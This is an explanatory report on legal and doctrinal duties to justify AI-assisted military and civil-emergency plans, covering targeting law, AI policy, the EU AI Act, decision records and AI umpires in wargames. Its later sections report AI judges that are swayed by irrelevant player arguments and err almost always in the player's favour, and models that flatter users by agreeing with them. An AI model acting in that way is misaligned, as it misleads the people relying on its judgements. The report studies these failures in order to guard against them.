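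## What do law and military doctrine require of those who adopt a plan?

When a plan fails, courts and military inquiries ask what a person had a duty to do before she adopted it and whether she did it, rather than dividing the plan into percentages. Most of these duties are older than AI, and they fall on people, armies and public authorities.

### Those who plan an attack

Suppose the commander who has to capture the bridge adopts a plan that starts with an air strike on a large building in the town, which her AI system has marked as an enemy headquarters. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places three main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack":

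- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- They must take all feasible precautions, in their choice of weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
- They must not launch an attack if they can expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, if several targets offer a similar military advantage, those who plan or decide on an attack must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

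Because the article covers planning as well as deciding, it binds both the staff officer who proposes the building as a target and the commander who approves the strike. Software can't have a legal duty to verify a target, so if an AI system does the targeting officer's work, the people who use its output still have to make sure that someone has verified the target.

When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If the strike is two days away, the commander can probably send a drone over the building. If her troops are under fire from it, she may have to rely on the information she already has. AI can make more precautions feasible. If a system can compare the building with a list of schools and hospitals in a few seconds, she will find it hard to justify skipping the check.

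Article 57's detailed duties apply only to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy. Most of a campaign plan, such as its fuel, convoys and timings, is subject only to a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Article 57 also does not protect the commander's own soldiers. She could comply with it fully and still adopt a plan that wastes the lives of her tank crews. Their claim to a justification rests on doctrine and national law.

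### What a reasonable commander has to show

The law judges commanders by the information they had or should have obtained, not by what investigators learn later. In late 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic destroyed homes across northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. They did not come as he feared. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one because the danger had looked real to him at the time.

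An honest belief must sometimes also be reasonable. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. To defend the strike by that standard, the commander has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the AI for this kind of target, and that she didn't ignore a patrol's report of children going in and out.

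In May 1999, before today's AI, NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American intelligence officers were looking for a Yugoslav military supply office and got its location wrong. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address, an error similar to the outdated weight limit in the bridge accident. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should bear criminal responsibility, because others had given them wrong information.

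A commander who reasonably trusts an approved AI system might escape criminal responsibility in the same way. But in 1999 the United States still apologised, paid compensation and sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain the error step by step. The Chinese government found the explanation unconvincing, but it was entitled to one whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

Breaking Article 57 isn't automatically a crime either. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander commits the war crime of launching an excessive attack only if she knows that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. Careless reliance on bad software would rarely meet that test. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, so the law of war already fills part of the responsibility gap, although victims can then seek redress only from a government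 and not from an individual wrongdoer.

### Command responsibility

People often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything her unit does. In international criminal law, it has a narrower meaning. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by others if three conditions hold:

1. The people who committed the crimes were under her effective command or control.
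2. She knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known.
3. She failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI badly because it requires a commander's subordinate to have committed a crime. An AI system that marks a school as a headquarters commits no crime because it has no criminal intent. If an officer on the commander's staff knowingly uses the system to hit civilians and she ignores it, the doctrine still applies. If everyone acts in good faith on a bad recommendation, the doctrine doesn't apply, and the commander's own duties under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I matter more.

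The doctrine is still a useful comparison for what commanders should do about software. A commander who hears that one of her companies has been shooting at ambulances can't wait for proof before she investigates. She has just as much reason to investigate if she hears that her planning system has twice confused ambulances with military lorries, although different rules would apply if she failed to.

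### Rules for weapons and rules for AI

NATO, the United States and the United Kingdom have added policies on AI to these older rules. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares their wording because Australian officers may have to work with all three. The policies differ in whether they cover an AI that only helps to plan.

| Policy | Does it cover planning aids? | Accountability | Traceability |
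|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021, strategy revised 2024) | Yes | Clear human responsibility | People can understand and review the system |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, only weapon systems | Human judgement over the use of force, and care by those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Relevant staff can audit and explain the technology and its data sources |
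| US AI ethical principles (2020) | Yes | Staff remain responsible for developing and using AI | Staff understand the technology, and its methods and data can be audited |
| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Appropriate human oversight and clearly established human responsibility | Relevant people understand the system and its outputs |

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that gets most of the attention, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy doesn't require a human "in the loop", contrary to a common belief. A commander may exercise her judgment when she decides where and when to release a weapon, and need not do so again before each shot.

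The directive explicitly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. If the commander's software only recommends the strike and a pilot carries it out, the directive doesn't apply to the software on its face, however much the recommendation influenced her. This is unfortunate, because some of the directive's rules would suit planning aids well. For example, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. They need a further approval if their algorithms, their missions or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. An army that applied the same rule to planning software would have to retest it when the enemy started hiding infantry in cellars.

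The directive may have changed since January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave in March 2026 as the date of the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the 2023 text remains the latest version known to have been published.

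The memorandum covers all national security AI, including planning aids, and requires it to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It holds commanders accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to explain why a system recommended a plan.

Two proposals would extend the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects and engages targets without an operator is itself an autonomous weapon, even if a separate drone carries the explosives. This definition would still exclude software that recommends a target to a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 goes further, covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including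 systems for operational planning. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved its own version in June, which stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the department to make the most of the technology.

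None of the policies in the table gives soldiers, victims or the public a right to hear the reasons for a plan. The policies ensure that someone is responsible and that specialists can reconstruct what the system did. An inquiry would need both, but other rules determine whether one takes place and who sees the result.

### AI in current operations

Planning software is already in wide use. In April 2025, NATO's operational headquarters chose the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for military planning (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). It connects NATO's command systems and can run AI models from several companies,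 including Mistral and Meta. It also has security accreditation for NATO's classified network, which the officer in charge said allowed NATO to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

A commander who relies on Maven can therefore say that NATO has tested and approved it. That approval shows that Maven meets the technical requirements and is secure enough for secret data, but not that it produces good plans. A headquarters that switches the platform to another model also needs new evidence.

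In the United States, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This could make it easier to trace how a plan came about, because there are fewer systems to search, but one faulty data source could also mislead many staffs at once.

Much less is known about what AI has contributed to actual strikes, and none of the accounts below establishes its contribution to any particular one. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces used AI tools to manage the data for their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decisions on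 what to shoot. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* also cites a Wall Street Journal report, which is not an official confirmation, that the military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure how much human attention each target got, since many people worked in parallel and staffs may have studied some of the targets for years. Only records of who checked what, and when, could show that. The House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposed amendment in June that would require a report to Congress on how the military used AI to plan, carry out and evaluate the strikes.

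On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted targeting, because AI leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that their concern went beyond weapons that choose their own targets. Under Article 57, it partly matters who creates the shortage of time. A headquarters that asks for 1,000 targets a day and assigns two officers to check them has a much weaker excuse for lacking time than a crew with ten seconds to react to an enemy missile, because the headquarters chose the pace itself.

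### Decisions to go to war

The decision to start a war belongs to political leaders and falls under a separate body of law. The UN Charter forbids states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A commander can therefore fight lawfully in a war that her government had no right to begin.

This law explicitly requires reasons in some cases. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and explain why this was necessary. Both reports usually come after the fighting has started. The British government has no general legal duty to ask Parliament before using force, but in 2013 it held a vote on military action in Syria, lost and accepted the result.

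A track record can't justify a strategic decision, because the decision depends on goals and acceptable risks, and because nobody can rerun a crisis to see whether sanctions would have worked. If an AI advises a cabinet to attack, its success in exercises therefore gives parliament no reason to accept the advice.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how expert assessments can distort a public justification. Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty and had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. Ministers could have questioned the people who wrote those assessments. An AI could make the problem worse if its estimate reaches the cabinet as a single percentage, without the analysts' doubts.

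After the inquiry, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that encourages officials to challenge the assumptions behind an operation. An AI could help by arguing against the favoured option. But members of parliament can judge only the reasons that ministers are prepared to defend as their own.

### A public authority's duty to give reasons

Civilian authorities generally have to explain more than armed forces do, although the duty varies between countries. EU law requires the Union's institutions to give reasons for their decisions. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and courts impose one where fairness requires it.

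In 2017, the UK Supreme Court cancelled a council's permission for more than 500 homes in a protected landscape near Dover. It did so because the councillors had not properly explained why they rejected their planning officers' recommendation of a smaller scheme. But when councillors follow their officers' advice, English courts usually assume that they did so for the reasons in the officers' report.

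Under that assumption, if an AI drafts the report and the councillors approve the recommendation, the report's reasons become the council's official reasons by default, even if nobody at the meeting thought about them. The councillors would have to write their own reasons only when they disagreed. A council that does this should at least have an officer confirm that they accept the report's reasons.

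American courts ask for a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to meet the rule with belts that drivers could easily detach, so the agency argued that the rule would do little good. But the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI that leaves an obvious option off its shortlist could expose an agency to the same objection, even if the agency examined every option on the list.

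American courts also refuse to uphold an agency's decision for reasons that its lawyers think of later. This rule, from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), is stricter than the view that any good reason will do. Suppose the county's emergency director approves the bridge route because the system ranked it first, and learns only after the accident that it was the best way to reach the care home. She can honestly tell the passengers that the route had this advantage. But if she ran a federal agency, a court reviewing her decision would normally not accept that reason, because she found it after she had decided.

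### What the EU AI Act adds

Two articles of the EU's AI Act of 2024 that cover "high-risk" AI systems are relevant to planning. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

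Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Many planning systems, usually including tools that compare railway routes, are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include systems that set priorities for sending out fire crews or ambulances, and it might include one that decides which streets get evacuation buses first. Some listed uses are not treated as high-risk if the AI only does preparatory work for a person's assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. A county that writes its own plan and has an AI criticise it may therefore face fewer obligations than one that starts from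 the AI's draft.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses. If the postponement is in force, those requirements do not yet bind a county in December 2026. The proposal did not directly postpone Article 86, but the right in that article depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules would also be postponed. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make some older systems comply.

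The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who made the software. If an army lends its planning system to a county to help with a flood, the system's use is no longer exclusively military, and the Act can apply to it.

### One resident's case and a whole city's plan

Article 86 would give only limited help to a resident whose street came last. She could learn that a system ranked the streets, that hers scored low because its houses have upper floors, and that an official confirmed the order. She wouldn't learn why the county bought forty buses and not sixty, or why it ranked streets by the number of people saved. Every resident of the city could receive a correct explanation of their own case without anyone having justified the plan.

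US law has long distinguished between decisions about particular people and general measures. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that landowners in Denver were entitled to a hearing before the city charged each of them for paving a street, because the amounts depended on their particular properties. In 1915, it held that nobody was entitled to an individual hearing when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. People affected by a general measure had to protect themselves through politics.

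Those who adopt a general plan may still have to justify it. Under an EU directive from 2001, authorities that adopt certain plans, such as those for transport or land use, must study the environmental effects of the reasonable alternatives, consult the public, and state why they chose the plan over those alternatives. This is much closer to what a city's residents need than Article 86 is. The new tram line would need such a statement. However, the directive excludes plans whose sole purpose is national defence or civil emergency, so the county's evacuation plan probably wouldn't need one.

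AI could make this difference matter more, because a city may look very open if a system can write a personal explanation for each of its 200,000 residents. The residents would still need one public document that sets out the alternatives and the criteria, and a meeting where they could object to them.

### A signature without a review

Suppose the emergency director signs the forty-page plan after four minutes. Whether her signature satisfies the law depends on which rule applies.

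Approving a plan without time to read it doesn't satisfy Article 26 of the AI Act, where that article applies, because the official lacks the support to oversee the system. EU data protection law similarly restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender has the formal power to decide.

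For an attack, the commander's signature does not meet her legal duty if she could feasibly have verified more. She may rely on her staff to check, as commanders always have, but they must actually have done so. If an emergency really allows only four minutes, a quick decision can be lawful, especially if people tested the system and set its limits beforehand. Simpson's view that responsibility rests mainly with the authorising body is most persuasive in such a case, although Article 57 still binds the commander.

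Ordinary administrative law makes it easier for an official to sign a plan without properly considering it. In 1936, in a dispute about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held that the official who decides must actually consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and summarise it. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that lawyers should not have questioned the official about how he had reached his decision. The duty to consider the evidence is hard to enforce when officials normally can't be asked whether they did so. If the AI has written forty pages of sensible reasons, a court may never find out that the director read only three pages.

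Another risk is that an authority may disown a computer-generated letter because no official made the decision it appears to record. In a 2018 Australian case, a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to excuse a taxpayer named Pintarich from most of the interest on his debt. He paid the sum the letter asked for. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake, and a majority of the Federal Court agreed that no decision had been made, because the official had never reached a conclusion about the interest. One judge dissented on the ground that people need to be able to rely on what an authority sends them.

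If other courts followed the majority, residents might learn after a flood that the evacuation plan they had relied on was never legally a decision. The dissent seems fairer to them. An authority that issues a plan under an official's signature should have to take responsibility for it and explain why the official had only four minutes to read it.

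## Who should justify which part of the plan under each arrangement?

The emergency director who signs a forty-page plan has to answer for it, but she can't supply every reason behind it, because she didn't measure the river or test the software. At least five things in a plan need reasons: its goals and how much each one counts, its facts and forecasts, the options the team considered or left out, the final choice, and the decision to use an AI system. The same person is rarely the best one to defend both the river forecast and the goals.

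### Three flood plans

Suppose the county is choosing between three flood plans. An AI system scores each one from 0 to 10 on safety, continuity of services (such as keeping the hospital open) and equal treatment of neighbourhoods. It multiplies these scores by weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adds up the results. Plan A scores 9, 3 and 7, so its total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.8.

| Plan | Safety | Continuity | Equal treatment | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with the first weights if A's safety is 8 |
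|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Winner | | | | A | C | B |

Any of the three plans can win, even though the arithmetic is correct each time. Plan A's lead is fragile, because C overtakes it if 0.05 of the weight moves from safety to continuity, and B overtakes it if A's true safety score is below 8.2. The system can easily calculate these tipping points, and the director should ask for them because they show which numbers need the strongest justification.

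The county council should defend the weights, because no measurement could establish that safety deserves exactly 0.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built by AI, calls the right to decide what a system ought to do "specification authority" and adds that this right doesn't make anyone infallible. If 0.5 was the software's default, the council has to examine and adopt it before anyone can call it the county's view.

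Plan A's score of 9 for safety is mostly a forecast. The hydrologist can defend the expected water levels, the transport planner can defend the travel times, and the software's developer can show how accurate the system has been. Somebody must also defend the scale, on which one point of safety might stand for ten injuries and one point of continuity for a day without school. Changing the scale would affect the result as much as changing the weights, so the council should approve the scale too.

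Plan B's score of 4 for equal treatment depends on how equal treatment is defined. A plan could give every street the same warning time and still leave people without cars in more danger. The council should choose the definition and the planners should apply it.

The planners must also defend the list of plans. Suppose the list omits a Plan D that would score 8, 6 and 6. With the original weights, it would get 7.0 and beat the other three. If the system drew up the list, the planners need to find out whether it evaluated Plan D and excluded it or never evaluated it.

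The director has to defend the choice itself, and she can't do that just by saying the plan scored highest. In a weighted total, Plan A's high safety score makes up for its 3 on continuity. If the county rejected any plan that scored below 4 on anything, B would win instead. So if she chooses A, she has to explain why a 3 is tolerable, perhaps because the hospital's generators will last until the water falls. If the council can't agree on how to trade safety against continuity, she might prefer B. It scores 7 on both, so its total stays at 6.4 however the council divides the weight between them. She would then have to explain to the neighbourhoods that fare worst why a 4 for equal treatment is acceptable.

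### Who owes which reasons

The table below shows who should carry out these duties under each arrangement. It covers the decision-maker, the planners and the authorising body, as well as the developer, who builds the AI system, and the integrator, who fits the system into the organisation and mediates between developers and users.

L marks a duty that the law imposes in at least some settings, such as an attack or a civilian decision for which an authority must give reasons. A marks a duty supported only by argument, and D marks a disputed duty.

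| | The AI plans alone | The AI proposes and a person approves | People and the AI plan together | People plan and the AI criticises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and weights | Authorising body (A) | Decision-maker (A) | Decision-maker, also for goals that change along the way (A) | Decision-maker (A) |
| Facts and forecasts | Developer for the system's accuracy (A), integrator for local data (A) | Planners for what they can check (L), developer for the system's accuracy (A), integrator for local data (A) | Planners (L), integrator for local data (A) | Planners (L) |
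| Options | Authorising body for the limits it sets (A), developer for how the system searches (A) | Decision-maker for asking what else was possible (L), integrator for options that the set-up rules out (A) | Planners (L) | Planners (L) |
| Final choice | Authorising body (D) | Decision-maker (L), or mainly the authorising body if she can't judge the plan (D) | Decision-maker (L) | Decision-maker (L) |
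| Use of the AI | Authorising body (L) | Authorising body for approving it (L), decision-maker for relying on it this time (A) | Authorising body for approving it (L), planners for how they used it (A) | Authorising body for approving it (A), planners for the criticisms they rejected (A) |
| What the AI must supply | Its inputs, options, scores and choice, and an alarm when conditions differ from those in the tests | The best alternatives, with scores, sources and tipping points | Each change it proposes, with its source | Specific objections that planners can check |

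A duty marked L may not bind every county. For example, the EU duty to explain rejected alternatives probably doesn't cover an evacuation plan, so argument may be the only basis for that duty there.

When the AI plans alone, the authorising body has to prepare most of the reasons before the flood. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from a system that gathers data to one that directs itself. Annett and Giordano argue that as autonomy increases, people exercise judgement more in design and policy and less at the moment of action, and responsibility spreads across everyone who worked on the system. For the highest level, they recommend institutional control, testing before use and limits set by doctrine. They offer no data for this, but it fits the county's position on the night of the flood, when the director was asleep.

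Even if people set good weights in advance, the system still chooses the plan. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by Britain's data protection regulator on hiring software, helping to configure the system doesn't count as human involvement in its decisions. The people who configure it finish long before any candidate applies, so they can't change the outcome for a particular candidate. A county could therefore justify its weights very well even though nobody has judged the plan they produced.

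Someone who made none of these decisions may still have to explain them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workplaces where workers had to explain an AI system's decisions to customers. A police officer who tells Mill Street residents to wait for the last buses would be in the same position. The authorising body owes her an explanation that she can pass on to the residents, but she doesn't have to justify the order of the streets to them.

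The disputed entries all concern the final choice. If the AI plans alone, its choice may fall into a responsibility gap. If a person approves a plan she can't judge, Simpson would place responsibility mainly on the authorising body, while Baum and colleagues want the person to know enough to bear it. Practitioners are divided too. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group of software architects agreed that a human must always be accountable, but one participant said that people would not accept "a single person on a huge system". The alternatives that participant saw were for the AI's supplier to pay for any damage or for the organisation to employ enough staff to oversee the system. Compensation would help flooded residents, but only the second alternative would give them people who can explain the plan.

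The developer's duties matter because the director can't pass on information she doesn't have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that companies in a supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when their products interact. Before it signs the contract, a county has the most power to demand test results and disclosure of known weaknesses.

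### The integrator

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines AI advice on whether to go to war. It describes integrators as sandwiched between developers, who often know little about war or politics, and users, who often know little about AI. It observes that nobody notices integrators who do their job well, and that when something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error".

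Those two labels don't fully explain the bridge accident. The software may have worked as designed and the director may have done nothing wrong, but somebody had connected the software to the outdated file. An integrator should be able to say where each number comes from, who updates it and what the system does if it is missing.

Sound technology can fail because of how people use it. Müller and colleagues give the example of the Japanese navy in 1942, which kept using the same codeword for a location. This helped American codebreakers work out that the navy's next target was Midway. With better integration, the users would have learned to vary their codewords. Likewise, a county's integrator should teach planners that a safety score of 9 depends on which bridges the system treats as open.

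Integrators may lack the power to do this. Müller and colleagues point out that senior users can overrule many integrators, and can fire those who are outside consultants. Some may keep quiet about problems as a result. Integrators also have too few users to run ordinary comparisons between designs. Müller and colleagues recommend training, minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, and regular discussions with users. An integrator should also be able to send the decision-maker a written objection and get a written reply. Otherwise, an organisation could blame the integrator for bad data without giving them the authority to fix it.

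Müller and colleagues also set out ten questions for each group and rate how well each group usually handles them. They rate users as weak at interpreting the AI's output, developers as weak at judging its purpose and politics, and both developers and integrators as weak at preparing for emergencies. These ratings are based on their own experience, not a survey, but the one on emergencies should worry a county, because somebody has to decide in advance who will switch the system off in an emergency and how staff will plan without it.

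The county can compare last week's river forecast with what the river did, which gives its integrator one advantage over people who work on decisions to go to war.

### What it takes to own a plan

According to Wilcox and Metcalf, good staff officers "own" the problem, treating it as if the outcome will affect them personally. They do this for the commander, whose decision depends on their recommendation, and for the soldiers who will carry it out.

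A person can own a plan in this sense without having thought of it. The transport planner can own a bus route that the AI suggested if she has checked the bridges, can explain the route without reading out the AI's text, and knows what would make her change it. If the director asks why Plan A gets a 9 for safety and the planner can only repeat the AI's paragraph, she doesn't own that score yet.

In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a planner at the Pentagon, fears a staff that can't explain its conclusions and agencies that excuse themselves by saying "the computer did it". One of Canter's own assignments shows that goals also need someone who can justify them. A senior official signed a memo ordering staff to combine several streams of reporting in a new tool by a fixed date, then left office days later. The memo named nobody to contact, went to the wrong office several times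 and reached Canter weeks late, and the assignment failed completely. Canter thinks an AI would have found the right office much faster, but it couldn't have replaced the official who wanted the tool and could say why.

A planner who treats a plan as her own may defend it after she should have dropped it. The people who test the reasons for the plan should therefore not be the people who wrote them.

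### A record of who contributed what

After a day of joint planning, people may honestly disagree about whose idea the old bridge was. A short record kept during the work prevents this. For the flood plans, it might look like this:

| Time | Change | Proposed by | Accepted by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Plan A gets 9 for safety | AI system, version 4 | Hydrologist | Forecast matches the last flood |
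| 10:40 | Weight of continuity rises from 0.3 to 0.4, safety falls to 0.4 | Transport planner | Nobody yet | Hospital generators last only one day |
| 11:15 | Team drops Plan D | AI system, version 4 | Transport planner | Needs six more buses |

The second entry would make C the winner, but nobody with the authority to change the weights has accepted it. The third gives the director a reason to ask whether the county could borrow six buses.

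Automatic logs cover only part of this. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks that logs record the system's identity, the time, the input, the output and the operator, and that the organisation keeps them for at least six months, the Act's minimum. Six months is too short for a flood plan, because the next flood may come years later. A log of inputs and outputs also omits why people accepted an output and which options they dropped before consulting the AI.

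*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns that after a bad decision it is nearly impossible to find out what happened without detailed logs, which makes it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends a continuous archive of what the system did and what its operators entered. It says that each autonomous action creates "obligations for human justification", which operators, designers and commanders share.

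People should give a reason when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If only disagreement requires a written reason, a tired planner has an incentive to agree.

The record is more useful if people form their own view before seeing the AI's. Experiments on deciding first have had mixed results, but the practice at least shows where people and the AI disagree. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that hides the AI's assessment until reviewers finish their own, then shows both side by side with the passages that support the AI's view. If the hydrologist had given Plan A an 8 before seeing the AI's 9, the team would know that the one-point difference decides between A and B, and could look into it that afternoon.

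A reason written down before the flood is better evidence than one remembered afterward. But a record can't prove that the stated reasons were the real ones, and people who know that a court may read it may write defensively.

### An opposing team

Once the planners have written down their reasons, a separate team can try to refute them. The team has to question the goals and the list of options as well as the plan itself, which is what the opposing side in a wargame usually tries to defeat. For Plan A, the team might look for an outdated weight limit, propose Plan D, or ask the hospital how long its generators actually last.

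An AI can join this team. Canter suggests using one as a devil's advocate, partly because models that try to please their users would otherwise reinforce the habit of agreeing with the boss. But if this AI relies on the same files as the system that wrote the plan, it may repeat the same mistake about the bridge. At least one person on the team should therefore check some facts at their source.

Planners will be tempted to dismiss objections. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the wargame designer James Moorhouse writes that when players dismiss an opponent's move with "that would never happen", it is often one of the more useful moments of the day. The exchange reaches the final report only if someone writes it down. The opposing team should likewise record every objection that the planners reject, and who rejected it.

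### An umpire for arguments

If the planners and the opposing team disagree about whether an objection succeeds, they can use a matrix game to settle it. A player states an action and gives reasons why it would work, and other players give reasons why it wouldn't. An umpire turns the arguments into odds, and a roll of the dice usually decides. For example, a planner might argue that the buses will reach the care home in time because the drivers have practised the route. The opposing team might reply that the drivers practised in daylight and the flood will probably come at night.

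Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how consistently AI systems do the umpire's job, using 378 actions from nine scripted games. Under the games' rules, each player states a chance of success and lists pros and cons. An action succeeds if

roll + modifier ≥ difficulty

where the roll comes from a 20-sided die and the difficulty is (100 − stated percentage)/5 + 1. The modifier is the number of pros minus the number of cons, up to 3 in either direction, and the player's resources can change it further. In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance, which gives a difficulty of 9. With a modifier of 2, a roll of 10 becomes 12 and the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the same roll failed.

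Counting arguments is crude, because three weak pros outweigh one decisive objection. An AI judge can weigh them instead, but its rulings are less consistent. Epstein had the same judges rule twice on the same actions with the same rolls. On the second run, 3–6% of outcomes changed when the judges started from the rulebook's numbers and adjusted them, compared with 14–16% when they set the numbers freely.

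A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successful actions rose by only 8, and comparing only the totals would miss most of the changes. The judges could also report that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein had no human umpires for comparison, so the experiment measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right. Epstein also runs a wargaming consultancy that could benefit from wider use of these methods. Still, the results support two easy precautions: running the judge again and counting how many rulings a conclusion depends on. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed with every judge that Epstein reran. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one repeat, in a single game. If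 the case for Plan A depends on one ruling about how long a bus takes, the team should check that ruling by timing the bus.

AI umpires can also be too easy to persuade. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 language models as referees in a role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll. They got this wrong in 3.6% of cases when the player simply stated the action, but in 17% when the player added a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as that a wall's rough bricks made it easy to climb. Almost all the mistakes favoured the player. With irrelevant reasons, the error rate ranged from 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 43% for GPT-5.4, so an organisation needs to test the model it plans to use.

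Flood planning is very different from a role-playing game, but planners also give plausible reasons that don't bear on the question. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, an AI adjudicator that makes no arguments of its own and can't see who is arguing. In the county, this would stop the director's argument from winning just because it is hers, but it wouldn't expose an irrelevant argument.

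A person should make the final ruling. Moorhouse thinks AI often drafts decent rulings, but when a senior player objects in front of everyone, somebody with enough standing has to make the decision and defend it. Moorhouse also advises teams to settle at the start who checks the AI's output, what they check it against and who signs the report.

### Signs of empty approval

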